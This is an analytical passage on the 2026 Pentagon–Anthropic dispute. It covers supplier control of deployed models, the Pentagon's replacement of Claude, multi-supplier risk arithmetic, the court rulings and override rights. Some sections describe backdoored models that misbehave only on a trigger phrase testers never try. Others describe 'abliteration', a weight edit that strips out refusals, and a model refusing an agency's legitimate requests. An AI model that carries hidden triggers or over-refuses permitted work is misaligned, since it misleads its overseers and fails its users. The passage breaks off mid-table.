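Missed attacks are harder to measure because there are few real attacks to test on. Past wars make poor tests, since a model may have learned from its training data how they ended. An agency could instead run a model alongside its analysts for several years, without acting on the model's alarms, and compare those alarms with what happens.

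## Whether a supplier can stop a model in use, and whether it can be replaced

The risk to a military of relying on a private supplier depends on whether the supplier can stop a model already in use and how quickly the military can switch to another. For Claude, the California court record is fairly clear on the first point. The Pentagon tested the second when it removed Claude from its systems between March and October 2026.

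### Control after delivery

Michael wrote in his memorandum of 2 March that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and he made several claims about what could go wrong with Claude. Anthropic answered with declarations by its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted these declarations.

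| Michael's claim | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access a deployed model or shut it down |
| Anthropic could change Claude's behavior during an operation | Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use |
| Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own |
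| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon tests each model on realistic tasks beforehand, and it does not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software found tampering |

A model does not drift with use, because running it reads its weights without changing them. It can still become outdated, since a model trained before an enemy fielded a new missile will have no information about that missile. That is a reason to want new versions, but it gives Anthropic no way to interfere with the old one.

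The declarations come from a company with billions of dollars at stake, and Judge Lin accepted them largely because the government offered no evidence against them. A party must produce evidence to dispute a fact at that stage of a lawsuit, so her acceptance is weaker support for the company's claims than independent verification would be. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, so they were in the best position to find a hidden connection to Anthropic, and they had good reason to look for one.

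The government changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in updates. In a later filing, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

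The finding applies to Claude as the Pentagon deployed it, but other arrangements give a supplier more control. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can cut a customer off in moments, as Anthropic did to its commercial users in June when it disabled two models for everyone. If OpenAI's cloud-only agreement works as the company describes, the Pentagon may have switched from a supplier that couldn't interfere with a running model to one that can.

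### What a supplier can still do

Anthropic still had influence before delivery and through the contract.

- It could train refusals into the next version. A refusal that testers miss may first appear during an operation, which makes it the likeliest way for a supplier's choices to surprise a commander. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) complained about exactly this, the prospect of Claude unexpectedly blocking some applications.
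- It could withhold new versions. The old model would keep working, so the harm would grow over months as adversaries adopted better ones. Cyber units would suffer first.
- It could end the contract or let it lapse. The copy on the classified network would still run, but the military would no longer have permission to use it and would lose the supplier's help with faults.

The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a new version of its model before delivering it, which they called "model poisoning". Testing offers only partial protection. If a flaw shows up in one of every 10,000 prompts, testers who try 5,000 typical prompts have a 61 percent chance of missing it, and those who try 30,000 have a 5 percent chance. But a saboteur could train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers who never type that phrase will not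 find the flaw however many prompts they try.

Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of poisoning its models, though she did not rule it out. She pointed out that many other military software suppliers could also put something harmful into an update. The Pentagon also decides when a new Claude model goes into service. If it distrusts the next version, it can keep the one it has already tested, though it would then fall behind.

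The government said this danger existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. It also limits the protection that override rights can offer, because an "any lawful use" clause would not deter a company willing to poison its model in secret.

### Refusals, exceptions and a question about a raid

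The government relied on three episodes to show that Anthropic might interfere. In one, which its briefs cited repeatedly, the commercial model refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic told the Pentagon in an email during the negotiations that the problem was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly.

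In this episode, an agency with a legitimate task ran into limits designed for the general public and needed Anthropic's cooperation to get past them. That is a practical problem, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. A government that expects such refusals has good reason to test a model on an agency's real work before staff depend on it, and to stay on good terms with the supplier.

Michael's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. His 24 March declaration based this on the disputed remark of 4 December 2025 about calling the company for exceptions. Lin found no evidence of any wider demand, and Amodei wrote in February that the company had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

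Even in Michael's account, the remark was about exceptions to a ban. If hundreds of drones were attacking a base, the commander might want Claude to choose and engage targets without human involvement. A contract with a strict ban would forbid this. If the commander could call the company to ask for an exception, it might agree, though perhaps not until the attack was over. The Pentagon was right to object to requiring an officer to telephone a company while under fire. The two sides could have written exceptions into the contract in advance, such as one for defense against incoming weapons.

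"Veto" overstates the power Anthropic would have had. The company could not see or block the military's use of the model, so a commander who did not call for approval would have risked a contract dispute afterward. Only a refusal already built into the model could have stopped the system from working, and Anthropic could not have removed that refusal by approving the use over the phone.

There is less evidence about Anthropic's question after the raid on Maduro. Michael's declaration of 17 March attributed it to an unnamed executive. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, thought the operation immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. Asking whether a product performed well is part of a supplier's job, but a supplier that asks whether the mission was justified may be preparing to object to the next one. Michael himself wrote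 that the existing terms clearly permitted the use, so Anthropic would have had no contractual grounds for stopping it.

### The move off Claude

Trump's order of 27 February applied to every federal agency, and some dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week. The government's lawyers described such changes as "choosing amongst optional AI models". An optional model is easy to remove, but the Pentagon and its contractors had built Claude into other software.

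People who knew those systems expected the move to take much longer than the 180 days the Pentagon allowed. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reported that users inside the department thought it could take 18 months, because they would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections and recheck everything. Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns* quotes Saunders, who has helped military organizations adopt AI chatbots, as saying that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to another model.

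Within days of the break, in early March, the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as possible replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The tests were meant to show which models 25 "power users" preferred. Lin's injunction of 26 March left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation on 25 September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

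On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026), a Russian business report, had given the same percentage and target two weeks earlier. The percentage may not have changed because it was a rough estimate or because the last tenth was the hardest to move.

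On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has stopped using Anthropic's products", according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was 220 days after Trump's order, longer than the original six months but much less than the 18 months that users had forecast. Genbeta writes that nobody has explained why the removal ran more than a month past the end-of-August deadline, but the Pentagon's second memorandum had extended that deadline to 29 September, six days before the official spoke.

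Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. It cites former defense officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to present the move as nearly complete, and the BBC's sources may not have known about every system. Both accounts could be partly right if the main Maven tools had moved but some connected applications had not. If the BBC's sources are right about Maven itself, replacing Claude in its most important military role took about seven months.

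A former defense official gave the BBC a plausible reason why the removal was slow to finish. Tools like Claude are not "plug and play", the official said, and they are painful to remove once integrated (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

The experience also provides little evidence about a sudden loss, because Claude kept running during the war while the Pentagon tested and installed its successors. The Washington Post's sources had described this plan in March, McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. If a supplier had withdrawn its model without notice and been able to enforce the withdrawal, the same staff would have gone weeks or months without a replacement.

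### The cost, and what users thought

Public accounts of switching away from Claude mostly describe lost time. Saunders spoke of lost productivity as well as expense. An official told Fine Day Radio's source that staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, which Claude used to do. Pentagon programmers had also relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

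These details weaken the 90 percent figure, because a unit that returns to spreadsheets has stopped using Claude without replacing it. The Pentagon could meet its deadline even if some work became slower, so finishing in seven months would not prove the 18-month forecasts wrong, since those included rebuilding and rechecking what Claude had done.

Contractors also suffered. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and the need to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency, to a competing model. The associations were supporting Anthropic, and some of this damage came from the breadth of Hegseth's announcement rather than from the difficulty of changing models.

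Users gave very different opinions in March and September. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), an IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers. The contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally made operators comfortable with AI. Some users delayed switching, and others prepared to return to Claude once the dispute ended. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

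Michael was defending his own decision, and the contractor spoke anonymously. Both could still be right, because the suppliers released better models between March and September. Someone who compared Claude with an early substitute in March was judging different products from someone who used the new ChatGPT in the fall. Published results from the 25 power users trying each model on the same tasks would be better evidence than either man's remarks.

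### Several suppliers on one platform

Michael told reporters that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". If that model had been Gemini or another that fell behind, he said, troops would have been stuck with an inferior tool. He said the first priority is to have several models, since the leading one may change every month.

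The remark is a significant concession, because in February the Pentagon had described its exposure as the result of Anthropic's conduct. It had chosen four suppliers in July 2025 but still had only one model on its classified systems seven months later. Adding suppliers was slow even for unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported, more than eight months after the portal opened with Gemini.

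A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much several suppliers can help. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in any year, and that the suppliers decide independently. The chance that three of them all withdraw in the same year is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent

That is once in 8,000 years. But if all three models run on one cloud or inside one contractor's platform, and it has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, the chance of losing everything is:

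1 − (1 − 0.000125) × (1 − 0.01) = 1.01 percent

| Arrangement | All suppliers withdraw | All withdraw, or the platform fails |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 5.95% |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Three independent suppliers | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| Three suppliers that respond to the same crises | 0.63% | 1.62% |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk. A third adds little protection as long as all the suppliers depend on the same vulnerable platform, and a fourth would add almost none. At that stage, the Pentagon would gain more from being able to run its models outside Palantir's software or on a second cloud.

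The last row no longer assumes that suppliers withdraw independently. It assumes that one year in 20 has a crisis, such as an unpopular war, in which each supplier has a 50 percent chance of withdrawing. In other years the chance is about 2.6 percent, so each supplier still averages 5 percent. The chance that all three withdraw together is 50 times higher than if they withdrew independently. Suppliers face some of the same pressures. Scientific American reports that OpenAI added its surveillance limits after Sam Altman, its chief executive, came under heavy internal and public pressure. A war that led engineers at one company to protest would probably lead engineers at others to protest too.

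Having more suppliers also makes small disruptions more common. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one withdraws in a given year is about 14 percent. A force that must spend seven months rebuilding after each withdrawal gains less from extra suppliers than the table suggests. The figures assume that every important task already has a second model that staff have tested and can switch to quickly.

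The chance that a supplier will withdraw a model is unknown. The 2026 dispute cannot be used to estimate it, because the Pentagon, rather than the supplier, ended the use of Claude.

### What replaceability does to the case for override

After October 2026, it is harder to argue that the US military cannot do without a particular supplier's model, an assumption behind the case for override. The Pentagon removed what had been its only classified frontier model while still conducting operations against Iran, and the Pentagon official in charge of the matter says the change went well.

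Replaceability also reduces the need for a guarantee against withdrawal. In the invented example, suppose a contract cuts each supplier's chance of withdrawing from 5 percent to 1 percent. With one supplier, the total risk falls from 5.95 to 1.99 percent. With three independent suppliers, it falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The guarantee helps more if the same crises could lead several suppliers to withdraw, in which case it could cut the total risk by up to about 0.6 percentage points. A state with several suppliers therefore has less reason to compel any one of them, though it should still ask for enough notice to switch. If switching takes 220 days and the supplier gives 180 days' notice, the military has no replacement for 40 days.

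Being able to replace a model helps a state less when every supplier forbids the same use. The state would then need an override right, a model of its own or a supplier willing to change its terms. But companies competing for the same contracts have a strong incentive to allow the use. If they all said their models were too unreliable for it, that would be some evidence that they were right, though weaker evidence if they were responding to the same public pressure.

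A customer that can leave also has more bargaining power. Competition among suppliers let the Pentagon negotiate much of what Hegseth had threatened to compel by law. OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted some version of "any lawful use" in their contracts, and the Pentagon did not have to invoke the Defense Production Act against any of them.

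## Legal powers to compel or exclude a supplier

The Pentagon got its "any lawful use" terms from OpenAI, xAI and Google by bargaining. If a supplier refuses, the government can use its legal powers. The Defense Production Act lets the president order a company to supply something, and two supply chain statutes let the Pentagon exclude a company from its purchases. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with compulsion and exclusion at one meeting, then used only exclusion. Two federal courts have reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results.

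### Ordering a supplier to deliver

The main tool of the Defense Production Act is the priority order. Under section 101, the president can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders, so a factory that makes valves for airlines and the Navy would fill the Navy's order first. The president can also require a company to accept a defense order after finding the company "capable" of performing it. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, most of them routine.

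A company that willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a frontier model supplier, but the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. If obeying delays other customers' orders, the Act protects the company from paying them damages.

In Anthropic's case, a priority order could have asked for one of three things:

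- More of the existing service on the existing terms, for example extra computing capacity for Claude Gov. This is an ordinary use of the Act.
- The same model without the two contractual exclusions.
- A retrained model that no longer refuses certain requests.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act can be used to compel a supplier to provide a service it does not offer, and Anthropic could argue that a Claude without limits is such a service. On the narrow reading, the Act determines which customers a company serves first, not what it makes. Commerce Department regulations support this reading because they allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the company does not supply. Anthropic had excluded mass surveillance and autonomous warfare for as long as the Pentagon had used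 Claude, so it could argue that those exclusions were established terms.

The broad reading starts from the statute, which covers any company capable of filling an order, even if it doesn't usually sell the product. The Commerce Department wrote the grounds on which a company can reject an order and could change them. The government has also used its powers to order goods to its own specification before. In the 1960s the military used priority orders to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide made to the military's formula, and in 2020 Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators. Neither precedent is very close, because the chemical companies already sold the herbicide's main ingredients and General Motors was already working with a ventilator maker when the order came.

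The government would have a better case for ordering Anthropic to drop the exclusions than for ordering it to retrain the model. The exclusions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have complied without changing the model's weights, and the Pentagon could argue that it was ordering the same product as before. Retraining would create a new product and take months of skilled work. The Act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the president could not use it to order engineers to stay and do that work.

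Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the order compelled speech because code is a form of expression. The FBI found another way into the phone before an appeals court could decide. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, so the company could make a similar argument against an order to train Claude on different ones.

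A priority order is also a poor way to obtain the weights. It compels a company to sell, but Anthropic licenses its models and does not sell the weights. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike, because no statute authorized the seizure. A president who wanted to take a supplier's weights would need some other legal basis.

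### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes. Congress enacted section 3252 of title 10 in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 because it feared hostile parties would plant flaws in military computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes are similar but define the risk in different words.

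| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
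| Possible effect | To spy through the system, or to deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | To spy through the product, or to deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Purchases affected | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more widely |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

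Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain to committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary does not have to warn the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested that this is because Congress was thinking mainly of foreign adversaries, who generally lack a constitutional right to a hearing.

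Section 4713 gives the company more protection. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer make a joint recommendation, and the company receives notice of it and has 30 days to reply before the agency head decides. In an urgent case, the agency head can act first and hear from the company later. A company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explains.

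Hegseth used the urgent procedure. In its opening brief in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Trade associations led by TechNet (2026) told the court that the Pentagon had not followed the process section 4713 requires.

### The California court's reasons

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.

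To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for raising its risk level. The two exclusions had been in place for two years without causing alarm.

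The government argued that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of its terms, not to anything the company had said in public. This is a serious objection because Hegseth issued his ultimatum two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin answered that the dispute was already in the news by the time of the ultimatum, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk before the news coverage began.

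The breadth of the punishment supports Lin's conclusion better than the timing does. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military. When Lin asked at a hearing whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

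Lin's finding on due process rests on the rule that the government normally has to give a company notice and a hearing before it damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. A hearing might also have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models.

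The judge held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an "adversary" preparing sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped steps in the procedure. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. Michael, not the under secretary for intelligence, wrote the risk assessment while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

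The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he objected that she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

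### The D.C. Circuit's reasons

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems created a risk the statute covers.

The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that section 4713 is meant for hostile states and other bad actors. According to a summary by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic, the majority read "manipulate" in the definition as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling a product, and "deny" as declining to allow a use. Neither meaning implies a bad motive. The majority wrote that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that controls its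 model in a way that stops the military from using it for some task can be a supply chain risk, even if it acts openly and in good faith.

The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress applied "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, not to the other items in the list. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older statute has "an adversary". But lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, which suggests that it means something equally hostile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat.

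Henderson similarly concluded from the wording and the legislative history that Congress was addressing "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic met the definition. The passages that CCIA quotes from pages 44 to 51 of the opinion contradict this, as do her remarks at the hearing in May. There, she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

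Her strongest criticism is that the majority's reading is too broad. If enforcing a restriction counts as manipulation, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce its terms poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product as soon as the Pentagon finds those terms unreasonable. That could describe OpenAI, which says it runs classifiers to check whether the Pentagon is crossing the company's red lines. The Pentagon has no dispute with OpenAI at present, but under this reading OpenAI is protected only while the Pentagon approves of its terms.

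The majority also looked further ahead than Lin did. At the hearing, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, since the later one would be "totally different". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed model will not much reassure a judge who thinks this way. But every supplier's next model is unknown, so to single out Anthropic the Pentagon had to rely on the company's restrictions and on its own loss of trust.

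### Why both rulings can stand

Neither court reviewed the other's case. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue there over that exclusion and in California over everything else. The most important difference in wording is that section 4713 covers a "person" who might "manipulate" a system, while the statute in the California case covers an "adversary" who might "subvert" one. A company can therefore meet the first definition without meeting the second.

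| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Agencies may not carry it out (California) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California) |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Unlawful (California) |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Upheld (D.C. Circuit) |

The remaining exclusion applies to the Pentagon's systems and to contractors' work on them. It has little effect on the Pentagon's choice of model, since both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude at any time. It affects contractors more, because without it they could keep using Claude in products they build for the military.

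The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, although Anthropic had raised retaliation and due process there too. Part of the difference may be that Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are easier to see as punishment than the exclusion from Pentagon systems that the D.C. Circuit considered.

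The courts also described the cause of the dispute differently. In its April order refusing to suspend the exclusion, the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's refusal "the impetus for the determination", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin found the impetus was the company's public criticism. If Hegseth was reacting to a refused contract term, the retaliation claim is much weaker.

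The two courts disagree about urgency. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, because the Pentagon decides when any new Claude model goes into service. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could exclude the company at once. Lin's view is more convincing because Claude stayed in use for months afterward, including in a war. The Pentagon could probably have waited 30 days for Anthropic's reply, since it could wait 180 days to remove the product.

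### The pending appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* highlights Anthropic's warning in the petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

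The petition was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full courts grant very few such petitions. If the court grants this one, it will normally set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders the case.

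In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. An appeal from the August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit, and the government has 60 days from the entry of judgment to file one under federal rules. Even if the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about section 3252, the exclusion under section 4713 would remain. But a ruling that the exclusion violated the First Amendment would mean the two appeals courts disagreed about the Constitution, which would give the Supreme Court a strong reason to step in.

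### Irrevocable rights by contract

The government can also write its demands into its standard contract terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian agencies' contracts that would require suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would give the government an override right, because the supplier could not forbid a lawful use, and a form of assured access, because the supplier could not cancel the license over a lawful use it disliked.

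A clause like this binds only suppliers that agree to it, so it raises fewer legal problems than a priority order. But it gives the government less than the word "irrevocable" suggests, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers could still switch it off. The agency could sue, but would not have a working model in the meantime. To be fully effective, the clause would have to cover later versions and require the supplier either to keep the service running or to place a copy of the model on government computers.

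Only the surveillance exclusion, of Anthropic's two, matters much to civilian agencies, because they do not fight wars. It may matter more to them than to the Pentagon. Immigration and law enforcement agencies have more reason than the armed forces to search purchased records about Americans, and the Senate committee's proposed ban would not cover those agencies.

### Essential and dangerous at the same time

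Lin, as Amodei had earlier, saw a contradiction between threatening to compel Anthropic and calling it a risk. Anthropic had made a similar point to the D.C. Circuit, noting that Hegseth expected the company to keep supplying Claude for six months while he barred other contractors from using it.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a state can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it. Such a state might keep using the version it has tested while it looks for another supplier, which is roughly how the six-month phase-out worked.

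But Hegseth also wanted new models soon after their release, and those were the ones the government later said Anthropic might corrupt. Forcing a suspected saboteur to deliver them would increase that danger. Lin's inference is therefore sound for future models but weaker for the one already in service.

Excluding a supplier does the military little harm only if it has a substitute for the model, and compelling the supplier makes sense only if it doesn't. The Pentagon therefore had more reason to compel Anthropic than to exclude it in February 2026, but by October it had more reason to exclude the company.

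The government acts as a customer when it declines to buy from a company, and the Supreme Court has long given it wide freedom to choose its suppliers. Ordering a company to sell is an exercise of sovereign power and requires a statute that clearly authorizes the order. Lin thought the government had moved from acting as a customer to acting as a sovereign with the 2026 measures, because they were designed to deter other companies as well as to end a purchase.

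The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that line less important in practice. If the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because its terms are too restrictive, it can obtain an override right without a legal order, by threatening the supplier with what happened to Anthropic. The threat is strongest against companies that sell to defense contractors as well as to the Pentagon, because they could lose both kinds of customer. It would not work on a supplier willing to give up all defense work. To secure that supplier's model, the government would still have to test how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

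## What override does to safeguards and to limits on government

A supplier can grant an override right by deleting a ban from its contract terms or by training the model to refuse less. Opponents fear that training a model to comply will also change it in ways nobody intended. They also fear that a government freed from suppliers' limits will find it easier to break the law, because it largely interprets the remaining limits itself.

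### Permission and compliance

If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, the danger would have come from new uses, since officers could then have given Claude work that Anthropic had tested it for and found it unfit to do. The Claude already on classified networks would have been no more erratic and would have kept all its refusals, because deleting a contract term does not change the model.

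There are several technical ways to make a model refuse less. The supplier can switch off the separate software that screens prompts and answers, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can also retrain the model on helpful answers to the kinds of requests it used to refuse. Anyone who holds the weights can also edit them directly.

Removing some refusals is harmless and useful, as when an analyst needs a summary of a report on nerve agents, but it is hard to choose which ones to remove. Suppose that staff make 1,000 requests, of which 10 are plainly illegal, and that the model refuses those 10 and 50 legitimate ones, a refusal rate of 6 percent. The customer asks for 1 percent. One retrained model might meet that target by refusing only the 10 illegal requests, while another might meet it by refusing 9 legitimate requests and 1 illegal one. A customer who wants only the mistaken refusals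 removed has to measure refusals of legitimate and illegal requests separately.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" appears in P00003, a version of the company's 2025 prototype contract. The Intercept also obtained a document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 three weeks before its deal for classified networks.

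OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

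The Pentagon almost certainly made the request, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. It is much less clear whether OpenAI ever agreed. The company signed something called P00003 in February, but more than one draft could have carried that label. The lawyer may have made an honest mistake, or may have been right the first time. At the end of February OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to "remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". That fits its denial, but only the signed text would settle the matter.

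### What else changes when refusals go

The most direct public evidence on side effects concerns "abliteration", the method behind many "uncensored" open-weight models. An engineer compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on harmless ones. The average difference gives a direction, r, scaled to length 1. The engineer then removes the part of each relevant weight matrix W that points along r:

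W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The edited model can no longer write along that direction, and it mostly stops refusing.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether editing a model to remove its refusals changes anything else. It compared two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with an edited copy of each. All four models predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in 18 separate weeks, answering each question five times, for 5,400 decisions per model. The unedited models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any difference was a side effect.

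| | Google's model | Alibaba's model |
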